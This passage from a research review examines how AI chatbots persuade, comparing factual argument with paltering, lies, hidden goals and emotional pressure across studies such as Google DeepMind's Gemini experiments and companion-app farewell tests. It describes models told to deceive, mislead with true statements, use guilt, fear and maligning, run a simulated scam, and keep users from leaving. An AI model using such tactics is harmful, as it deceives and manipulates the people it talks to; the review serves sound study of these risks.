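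Competition between persuaders could help, since a chatbot arguing against the charge would have reason to describe the other seven studies. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) examines firms and political campaigns that use personal information to decide what to tell each person. The effects depend partly on how much competition there is and whether people are wary. Selection can benefit both sides, which makes sense if it spares people facts that don't matter to them.

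### Answering a direct question with a palter

The resident could also ask what happened in the second year. Research on people suggests asking helps less than it should. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) had 80 students each try to sell an imaginary piece of land, which was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyers were secretly working for the researchers and planned to develop it commercially. Each seller asked directly about these plans. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

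After an honest answer, 92 per cent of sellers believed that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 8 per cent after a palter (a true but misleading answer) and 3 per cent after a lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after a palter and $45.2 million after a lie. Paltering lowered this price by about 85 per cent as much as lying did, and perhaps by just as much, since the $1.3 million difference between them could easily be due to chance.

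People also find paltering easier to justify. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. The buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could tell the truth or lie, and the other could tell the truth or palter. Telling the truth gave a 30 per cent chance of a $1 bonus, paltering 60 per cent and lying 80 per cent. In the first group 55 per cent lied, while in the second 71 per cent paltered, even though lying gave a better chance of the bonus.

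People misled in this way judge it more harshly than those who mislead them. In the land experiment, sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they learned the truth. Trust then fell by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale for the palterers and 2.2 for the liars. In an online version, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8.

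In that version, palterers made 16 per cent more profit on the deals they completed, but 15 per cent of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2 per cent for the honest group. Overall, they earned no more than the honest group, even before anyone found out about the paltering. A chatbot used only to change someone's opinion doesn't need to reach a deal, and the person it talks to may never learn what it left out.

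Another group of buyers were told to answer directly, accurately and without lying, but 20 per cent still misled with true statements. The truth-constrained GPT-4o did something similar.

Researchers have questioned data in some other papers by Francesca Gino, one of this paper's five authors. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records what the other four said about where this paper's data came from. Three say that Gino helped collect data only for a survey of executives, not for any of the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

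### Whether a flood of facts is manipulative

Even true and fairly chosen facts might manipulate people who have no chance to think about them. In the comparison of AI with expert humans, the full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. In a conversation of 14 minutes, the median length in the first experiment, that is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to look up sources. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that people could end up "drowning in information" and unable to tell what matters. If the AI persuades people by overwhelming them in this way, it is bypassing their reasoning.

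Most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on this, however. The full-speed AI moved people by about 14 points and the slowed one by just under 10, so about 70 per cent of the effect remained when people had a minute and a half between short messages. Some of the lost 30 per cent must also come from people learning less. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which counts against the idea that long replies just wear people down.

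Opinions that people form without much thought also tend to fade faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again months later, both the AI and the human persuaders had lost most of their effect, but the AI had lost no larger a share. This is some evidence that people had thought about what the AI told them.

The AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Both explanations predict this difference, because people who know little have more to learn but are also less able to notice when a claim is weak or missing. A better test would show everyone the same replies and give only some people time to read slowly and look things up. If the extra time removed much of the effect, that would suggest the speed had been manipulative.

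The conspiracy experiments show that dense factual argument can leave people better informed. Under the truth constraint, GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation, and when it argued against a theory, belief fell by about 11 points. Nearly all the theories were false, so most of these people ended up closer to the truth. This doesn't prove that the method respected their reasoning, since people can be overwhelmed into true beliefs as well as false ones. But these participants had explained their reasons first, and the model responded to those reasons.

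The debunking model was one-sided too, because it was instructed to argue against the theory. But for most of these theories, the full evidence, including what each model left out, would support the debunking model's conclusion and undermine the promoting model's. Likewise, an honest advocate of the driving charge can lead with the first-year fall of 12 per cent, as long as the case for the charge still stands once the resident hears about the 3 per cent.

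## Whether emotional and psychological pressure adds anything

Lies and selective truths work by changing what a listener believes about the facts, but guilt, fear and false urgency can work without doing so, so they need separate tests. The largest such test is a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Telling a model to use pressure tactics made little difference to participants' views on public policy. It made more difference to their choices of investments and health supplements, but looser rules about truth may explain much of that gain.

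### The Google DeepMind experiments

Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on one of three kinds of question. Some considered a policy, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. Others divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. The rest chose between two fictional supplements for a problem such as poor sleep, one that worked faster and one that had fewer side effects.

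People then either read one-sided cards or talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. Both versions of Gemini had the same hidden goal. The pressure version also had instructions to use manipulative cues, while the goal-only version had a rule against deception and misinformation. Akbulut and colleagues counted eight cues:

- appeals to guilt, including guilt about doing nothing
- appeals to fear that exaggerate dangers or make them up
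- othering and maligning, which means unfairly blaming or disparaging another group
- sowing doubt about the person's environment, for example by suggesting that the news or the people around them can't be trusted
- sowing doubt about the person's own memory, judgement or perception
- false promises of a reward
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies from the pressure version contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8 per cent of those from the goal-only version. The most common cues were fear, maligning and guilt.

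The researchers measured belief change in two ways. People who started neutral or on the model's side counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Pressure version | Goal-only version | Cards |
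|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On policy, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the pressure version did significantly better at strengthening beliefs but not at getting people to change sides. In health, the pressure version beat the goal-only version on both measures, but it beat the cards only at getting people to change sides. The goal-only version strengthened fewer beliefs about supplements than the cards did.

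The policy result is weaker evidence against pressure than it may seem. The percentages above imply that, in a conversation with five replies, about 1.5 contained a manipulative cue in the pressure version and 0.4 in the goal-only version, so the experiment tested the effect of roughly one extra manipulative reply per conversation. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in the share of people who changed sides runs from about 3 percentage points lower with pressure to 10 points higher.

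The pressure version also did better in all six rows of the table, though only slightly in some. Each participant appears in just one row, so we can add the rows. Overall, 55 per cent of people who talked to the pressure version strengthened their belief or changed sides, compared with 49 per cent for the goal-only version. Leaving out health, where the gap was widest, reduces the difference from 6 points to about 4, with a rough interval from 1 to 7. The researchers didn't plan this calculation, but it suggests that the pressure version had a small real advantage.

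### Whether the advantage came from pressure

The pressure version may have done better because it was freer to make things up. This would have mattered most for the supplements, since the only information about them was the researchers' short descriptions. A model that followed the rule against making things up would soon run out of material.

Participants' ratings fit this explanation. For health, they rated the goal-only version 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable and the pressure version 3.32. They also found the goal-only version more repetitive. The gap in the knowledge ratings was 0.54 in health, 0.15 in finance and 0.04 in policy. The pressure version's advantage in changing beliefs was also largest in health, at about 11 percentage points, followed by about 5 in finance and 2 in policy.

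Three domains are too few to establish a pattern, and people may call a chatbot knowledgeable because it has just persuaded them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that Gemini's safety training may have made it stick closely to the supplied information when discussing health. They counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know how much pressure the model applied in the two domains where the pressure version did best.

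Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but the researchers combined the countries when they compared the two versions of Gemini. Pressure might therefore work better in some countries than the averages suggest.

### The comparison version also hid its goal

The goal-only version wasn't fully honest, because it had to argue for one side without revealing that it was doing so, whereas Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as relying on transparent goals. Their results therefore show roughly what pressure adds to a hidden agenda, but not how much the hidden agenda contributed.

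Hiding the goal may help a persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued with facts and evidence while concealing its aim. The chatbot was less persuasive when people first saw a notice quoting its instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide this. A notice without the quoted instructions made little or no difference, and the researchers ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points.

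In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot could still talk people out of conspiracy theories after telling them that it aimed to change their minds. But the experiment could have missed a drop of several points in persuasion. Telling people that a chatbot aims to persuade them also reveals less than showing them its instructions. A version of Gemini that was open about being one-sided might have persuaded fewer people than either version in the DeepMind study. Honesty would then look less effective than the comparison between those versions suggests.

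A smaller experiment also found no gain from adding tactics to a hidden goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary purchases or emotional problems with GPT-4o. Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option about 60 per cent of the time, whether the model had only a hidden incentive or also had a list of psychological strategies. With a neutral assistant, they did so 28 or 36 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional scenarios, the rate was about 42 per cent with either manipulative version and 13 per cent with the neutral one. However, the researchers also told the incentive-only version to consider each person's personality and vulnerabilities, so it was not really free of tactics. With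 only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 points. The version with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics such as charm, and used guilt in at most 5 per cent of its replies. Even so, 29 per cent of the people who discussed purchases with it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent for the incentive-only version.

### Counting tactics doesn't predict belief change

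If pressure drove persuasion, conversations with more manipulative language should change beliefs more. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six versions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or good for the user, and at each turn it could use one of three manipulative tactics, which a program had picked at random. In the other two versions, it gave balanced advice.

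People who talked to a model with a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. This doesn't show that manipulative tactics worked, because every model with a harmful aim could use them and no version argued openly and honestly for the same belief.

The researchers then scored the transcripts with several published tools for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Eight of the nine scores did not correlate significantly with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a rating of how persuasive the model was overall, had a correlation of 0.14 and so accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation.

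Shen and colleagues measured the size of each change in opinion regardless of its direction, and included conversations in which the model gave balanced advice. A tactic could therefore have steered people towards the model's side without making their opinions move further. Because tactics were chosen at random, a better test would be to compare which way people moved after turns when the program offered guilt as a tactic and after turns when it didn't. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

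### Why guilt can look worse than it is

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues were correlated with changes in belief and behaviour. When the model used fear or guilt, people were less likely to end up agreeing with it or acting as it wanted. People were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned others or sowed doubt about their environment. The researchers corrected these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, so accounts based on the first version may differ. They also didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so some of the weaker ones may be due to chance.

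*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) reports a larger gap in 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to Save the Children. All the persuaders were human. The researchers used three language models to label each of the persuaders' messages with one of 41 strategies or as ordinary conversation. Based on the main model's labels, 32.7 per cent of people donated when the persuader used guilt, compared with 56.0 per cent when the persuader didn't.

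The gap was nearly the same when measured with the other two models, though all three labeled guilt as present in only 16 conversations. In one typical message, the persuader said that children were dying of hunger every minute and asked whether the listener didn't want to help.

A gap this large could appear even if guilt had no effect. Suppose a chatbot in the invented town talks to 100 residents about the driving charge. Half are open to the idea and half are stubborn. Whatever tactic the chatbot uses, 60 per cent of the open residents and only 20 per cent of the stubborn ones will end up supporting the charge. The chatbot uses guilt when a resident resists, which happens with 40 of the stubborn residents and only 10 of the open ones.

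| Residents | Heard guilt | Of these, support the charge | Didn't hear guilt | Of these, support the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 6 | 40 | 24 |
| Stubborn | 40 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 14 (28%) | 50 | 26 (52%) |

The chatbot's appeals to guilt changed nobody's mind. Support is 24 percentage points lower among residents who heard them because the chatbot used them on the people who were hardest to persuade.

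Petrova and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for how positive and interested the listeners sounded. The odds of donating were still 40 per cent lower when the persuader used guilt, with an interval from 5 to 63 per cent lower. But the researchers averaged these measures over the whole conversation, including the part after the guilt. The adjustment may therefore have hidden some of guilt's negative effect on donations, or failed to capture how reluctant the listeners were at the start.

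A tactic can also look more effective than it is if persuaders use it mainly on people who are already receptive. In the donation study, 72.2 per cent of people gave when the persuader offered something in return, such as matching the donation, compared with 52.2 per cent otherwise, but persuaders may have made these offers mainly after the other person had shown willingness to give. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that calls to action had the strongest link to attitude change of the ten strategies it examined, and warns that models may choose strategies according to how receptive someone is.

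Differences between topics can also mislead researchers. One of the US policies in the DeepMind study was ending federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A model that argues for this will naturally question whether their news can be trusted, and that could count as sowing doubt. If people were easier to persuade about broadcasting than about facial recognition, sowing doubt would appear to persuade them even if it had no effect.

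Still, sowing doubt could help a persuader. Someone who stops trusting the news has less reason to keep believing what they learned from it, and may rely more on the chatbot. Maligning a group could work similarly, because people may discount arguments from those they have come to dislike. To test this, researchers would have to randomize when the model uses each cue, instead of letting it react to the listener.

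### Emotional and factual messages

Facts persuade people more than storytelling or moral reframing do in political conversations, but few experiments have compared a strong factual message from a model with an equally well-made one designed to provoke guilt or fear.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models seem to persuade less when prompted for emotional messages than for logical ones. One paper it cites, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 4,829 people on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. The experiments mainly tested whether model-written messages could change attitudes at all. They did, but this is only indirect evidence about emotion.

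Research on health communication offers more support for emotional appeals. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes three studies by Ji and Zhang on AI-written corrections to false health claims. Emotional appeal, logical argument and source credibility all contributed to how persuasive the corrections were. However, the emotional appeals may have been honest rather than manipulative.

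The tactics people rate as most persuasive may also not be the ones most likely to change their minds. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants rated the models' personal stories as most persuasive, but encouraging people to consider real organisations or sources had the highest rate of opinion change, at 83 per cent. The analysis covered only 73 people, all of whom had changed their opinion, so it can't show how often either tactic failed.

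Studying these questions with language models instead of human participants would be cheaper but might give the wrong answer. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' reactions with those of people in online discussions who had said whether a reply changed their view. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more to signs of credibility. A test on simulated listeners could therefore understate how much emotional pressure affects people.

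Simulated listeners can also change the persuader's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to a model playing the participant, 64.5 per cent of the pressure version's replies contained a manipulative cue, more than twice the share in conversations with people.

### Why pressure may backfire

The usual explanation is reactance, in which people resist because they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. In the donation conversations, people replied much less positively to guilt than to other strategies, and 27 per cent of their replies to guilt were negative. This is consistent with reactance, but people who were reluctant to donate would also sound negative.

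Pressure can also make it obvious that a chatbot is trying hard to win agreement. If it accuses the commuter in the invented town of putting convenience above children's lungs, the commuter may suspect that it has no good traffic figures. The accusation also takes up space that could have gone to evidence, which matters if people are persuaded mostly by information.

Guilt may be especially hard for a chatbot to use. People often feel guilty because they have let someone down, and most people have no reason to care whether a chatbot is disappointed in them. Guilt would probably work better in an app that people use for friendship or romance.

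There is some evidence that emotional and psychological pressure adds to persuasion. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells that GPT-4o, posing as a user, wrote to popular companion apps. The apps responded to 37 per cent of them with a manipulative message. Some messages tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, while others hinted at something interesting the user was about to miss.

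In experiments with 3,300 American adults, messages like these increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase came from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Some people may therefore have stayed to object, which would count as success for an app that measures engagement but not for a chatbot trying to change an opinion. The messages also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

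### Where pressure may work better

An honest persuader gains less of an advantage from facts when few are relevant to the decision. A chatbot arguing about the driving charge can cite traffic counts, bus times and pollution levels. Someone deciding whether to forgive a friend has little to look up, and much of the decision depends on how they expect to feel afterwards. A tactic that changes that expectation could directly affect the decision, and nobody could fact-check the new expectation.

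There is little evidence that emotional and psychological pressure adds anything. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people made harmful choices roughly 30 percentage points more often with an assistant that had a hidden incentive than with a neutral one. The increase was similar for financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and emotional ones, such as handling a quarrel with a friend. Adding a list of psychological strategies didn't noticeably increase harmful choices in either case. In the DeepMind study, the pressure version gained most where there were few facts to use, but it may have made up facts in those cases.

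These experiments also leave out many of the people whom pressure might affect most. As sensible precautions, Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition, and Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm. Someone who is lonely or frightened and has talked to a companion app every night for months may respond to guilt-tripping very differently from a paid participant who has just started using a chatbot.

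## Whether the answer changes for actions, sharing and lasting beliefs

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure what people say they believe straight after the conversation. Campaigns and charities usually want more than that, such as a signature, a donation, a post that other people will read, or an opinion that lasts until polling day. Facts have much less of an advantage over other techniques when the aim is to get people to act, but the techniques that work better than facts aren't necessarily manipulative. After the conversation, persuaders who argue for the truth seem to have an advantage. Debunking a conspiracy theory changed what people said they would post far more than promoting one did, and more of its effect remained when another model checked the claims.

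### Getting people to sign a petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested, with 14,779 UK adults, whether talking to a model made people more likely to sign real petitions, on causes ranging from nuclear disarmament to the welfare of mother pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website after the conversation, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

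A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It was harder to persuade people to do something more tedious. When the researchers offered to donate 3p for every click, up to 100 clicks, the conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that gain was no longer statistically significant once they excluded a petition on child poverty.

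The second experiment compared eight strategies.

| Strategy | What the model did | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose freely among all the others | 23.7 |
| Action plans | Helped the person decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Led the person from shared values to explicit pledges | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Aroused empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
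| Anticipated regret | Had the person imagine how they would feel if they failed to act | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Encouraged people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about impact | Showed what individual actions achieve | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Gave evidence that the cause was important and urgent | 16.2 |

The average across all eight was 19.7 points, so the four strategies with a range in the table must have averaged about 19.

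Facts about the issue came last for signing, despite being among the best strategies for changing attitudes. With about 1,000 people per strategy, the difference between any two has a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way. The combined strategy's 7.5-point lead over issue facts is fairly secure, but its 2.5-point lead over action plans could easily be chance. Issue facts still persuaded people to act. In the first experiment, they raised signing by 12 points, about as much as prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, which raised it by 13.

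Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the methods that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the rough 95 per cent intervals are wide (about −0.5 to 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.8), so the experiments could have missed a fairly strong link.

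The evidence about learning is firmer. In the first experiment, combinations that left people feeling they had learned more also changed attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between perceived learning and signing was −0.15, with a rough interval that reaches only about 0.4. Both correlations were almost the same in the second experiment.

One reason may be that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Someone who already thinks that farmers treat mother pigs badly needs a reason to spend two minutes on the petition now, rather than to hear the case again.

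### Which of these strategies are manipulative

The researchers chose the strategies from research on persuasion and did not sort them into honest and manipulative ones. Commitment escalation probably comes closest to manipulation as El-Sayed and colleagues define it. Suppose a chatbot in the invented town is collecting signatures for a petition supporting the £5 driving charge. It asks the commuter whether children deserve clean air, then whether the council should do something about traffic, and then whether they are the sort of person who speaks up. After three yeses, refusing to sign feels inconsistent, but none of those answers is a reason to think this charge would work.

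Emotional activation and anticipated regret could each count as honest persuasion or manipulation. An upsetting fact, like the exhaust fumes outside the school, may be relevant to the decision, but outrage can also lead people to decide before they have considered their doubts. Asking people to imagine regret is fair if they consider both choices, but here the model prompted them to imagine only the regret of not acting.

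Action plans are the easiest to defend because helping someone plan something they already want to do doesn't bypass their reasoning, although pressing a plan on someone who hasn't decided might.

Action plans produced slightly more signatures than commitment escalation, and at least as many as emotional activation or anticipated regret. The poor result for issue facts is therefore weak evidence that manipulation outperforms honest persuasion. An honest campaigner whose audience already agrees could do just as well by arguing less and focusing more on the practical steps. The combined strategy is harder to judge because the model could use any mixture of techniques, including facts.

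However, none of the eight versions was completely honest, because the researchers told every model, even the ones that gave facts, to hide that it was trying to persuade. Like the Google DeepMind experiments, this comparison therefore can't show how well an open request would have worked.

### Raising money with facts about what a donation does

Facts about a problem and facts about a solution may affect action differently. For example, someone who learns that a million children are hungry knows more about the problem but may feel that giving £1 is pointless, whereas learning what £1 buys gives them a reason to donate.

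In their comparison of AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues tried this second kind of fact in a fundraising experiment with 2,888 people. Each person received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to a control chatbot that discussed something else. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

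Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 per cent of the bonus (about 21p), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 per cent of the bonus. The difference was 14.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to Claude, but the larger difference was that donors gave 12.9p more on average.

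This is good evidence that a model told to use facts can persuade people to give small sums. It doesn't test facts against emotion, because no version of Claude had instructions to use guilt or outrage. Claude and the canvassers also differed in much more than strategy. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven techniques they were asked about, including emotional ones, and the largest gap was for helping them plan how to act. This may mean that Claude did more than recite facts. Or, as the researchers suggest, people who had just decided to give may have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

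The petition experiment allows a more direct comparison. Emotional activation and facts about impact each raised signing by 16.2 to 20.6 points, so their effects differed by at most 4.4 points.

Giving people more facts doesn't always change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. The AI advisers shared more facts than the human ones, and participants found them more convincing and trustworthy, yet donation decisions did not differ between the groups. However, the advisers may not have been trying to increase donations. If their advice led some people to give more and others to give less, the average could have stayed the same.

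Deception can also lead people to act. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the scammer builds trust before exploiting it. People trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to follow its request. Because the humans ran the same scam, the result shows how well chatbots can deceive, but not whether an honest request would have done worse.

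### Keeping people from leaving

Companion apps provide the clearest evidence that emotional pressure can change behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from real apps. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

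In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined that they used the app, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows both sets of results.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 43 |
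| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 60 |
| Asks why the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the plain farewell. The hint at something more to say kept them longest and did not measurably increase their intention to leave the app. The grabbing and begging replies kept people for less time and caused the most resentment. After seeing them, people said they would be much more likely to criticise the app to others.

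Pressure therefore doesn't always backfire, even when people notice it. Participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the plain farewell, but the one that made them curious seems not to have bothered them much. It also worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a relationship with the companion.

Guilt did not explain the extra time in any condition. The researchers had suspected that one short chat might not create enough closeness for people to feel guilty about leaving.

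People who stayed longer had not necessarily changed their minds about leaving. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many kept writing out of politeness, and one person told the begging companion that it had been "more than enough".

The plain farewell gave people no reason to stay, so these experiments compare manipulation with making no attempt to keep them. An honest companion could instead mention something useful and say what it is. For example, if the user had talked about a job interview the next day, it could offer to practise one question before they left. Some people would stay for that, perhaps for longer than 98 seconds.

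### How quickly opinions fade

A persuader who wants a signature needs the effect to last only until the person signs, while a political campaign may need it to last for months.

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they talked to GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. Similarly, about a third remained after a month in the US election experiment.

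The comparison with expert humans had a much longer follow-up, in which Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), about 14 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

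These figures suggest that most of the fading happens early. Suppose that 40 per cent of an effect survived each month. After ten months, which was the median gap, the share left would be:

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. The bottom of the interval for the actual effect, 0.4 points, is hundreds of times larger. The calculation mixes studies that used different models and issues, but no reasonable adjustment for those differences would close the gap. So a small part of the change in opinion seems to last.

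About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. This time, neither those who had talked to Claude nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. Save the Children kept the money from the first round, so a tactic that produces only a brief feeling can be worthwhile for a fundraiser, but a campaigner who uses it two months before an election may gain nothing.

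The follow-ups don't show whether honest persuasion lasts longer than manipulation, because they combined conversations with different mixtures of true and false claims, and the researchers didn't compare how long the effects of each lasted. Honest persuasion might last longer because a person can remember a good reason and come across more evidence for it, while guilt wears off and lies may be found out. But a vivid lie might be easier to remember than an accurate statistic.

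### What happens when someone corrects the lies

The commuter in the invented town might hear from a chatbot that traffic fell by 40 per cent, then read in the local paper a week later that the true figure was 3 per cent. If lies persuade people at first but lose their effect after a correction like this, their advantage is less valuable than it looks.

Costello and colleagues tested an immediate correction in their conspiracy experiments. After a model had promoted a theory, participants read that the model might have used false information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and was told to rebut each false claim. One participant's belief that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during the original conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

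The correction more than reversed the promotion's effect in both experiments. On average, belief fell by 19.2 points in the first, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below.

The promotion may still have had some effect after the correction. People who heard only the case against their theory finished about 12 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 13 points below it in the second. Compared with them, people who heard the promotion and then the correction were still about 6 and 10 points more inclined to believe. They may have retained some of the false case, but the gap could also exist because rebutting particular claims is less persuasive than arguing against the whole theory.

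In the fourth experiment, the researchers also gave the corrective conversation to people who had talked to a debunking model. The effect of promoting a theory reversed again, but the effect of debunking remained. This result favours honest persuasion more clearly than the immediate changes in belief did, because both kinds of persuasion were followed by the same kind of check, and the one that relied more on false claims did worse.

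The check suited the debunking side in one respect, because GPT-4o was looking for false claims and a model arguing against a false theory has less need to make any. A skilled liar trying to undo the debunking might have had more success. Paltering, which misleads with true statements, would also be harder to correct this way.

Outside an experiment, people rarely get such a thorough correction. The commuter isn't told that the chatbot was dishonest, and doesn't have a second conversation a few minutes later with another model that has the transcript. They may never see the article in the local paper, or may not connect it with the chat.

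The researchers corrected false beliefs at once, for good ethical reasons, so they couldn't find out how long those beliefs would otherwise have lasted. On debunking, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that followed people for up to two months and found that conversations with AI durably reduced conspiracy beliefs. There is no equivalent figure for beliefs that a model has promoted.

### What people are willing to post

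A false belief does more damage if the person who holds it passes it on. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write an imaginary social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share each one. Five language models rated whether each post supported or opposed the theory. The researchers counted a post as one the participant would share if the stated likelihood was above 50 out of 100.

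After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Conversations promoting the theory had much less effect. The share who would publish a supportive post rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 8.5 with Grok 4 and about 4 with Gemini 3 Pro. None of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, the share fell by 20.8 points.

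In conversations where the models followed instructions, debunking the theory changed posting about three times as much as promoting it did. Across all conversations the ratio was 28 to one, but that figure misrepresents how people respond to lies because it includes conversations where GPT-5.2 refused to promote the theory or argued against it.

Differences in belief don't fully explain the difference in posting. Promoting and debunking moved beliefs by similar amounts, and among people whose beliefs hadn't moved towards the model's side, debunking still had a larger effect on posting than promoting did. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can harm their reputation. Someone might think a theory is 70 per cent likely to be true and still not want to endorse it publicly.

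If that explanation is right, the result may not apply to other false claims. Endorsing a conspiracy theory can be embarrassing whether or not it is true, so people may have been protecting their image rather than responding to the quality of the evidence. A false claim about school funding carries much less stigma, so a model that promoted one might have more influence on what people post. The models on both sides were also allowed to lie, so the experiment shows an advantage for arguing against conspiracy theories, not for honest methods.

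According to PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, outrage can draw attention to a petition on social media but doesn't always get people to sign it. The research didn't involve AI persuaders, but it suggests that a model trained to get posts shared might learn different tactics from one trained to collect signatures.

### A fairer test of honesty and pressure

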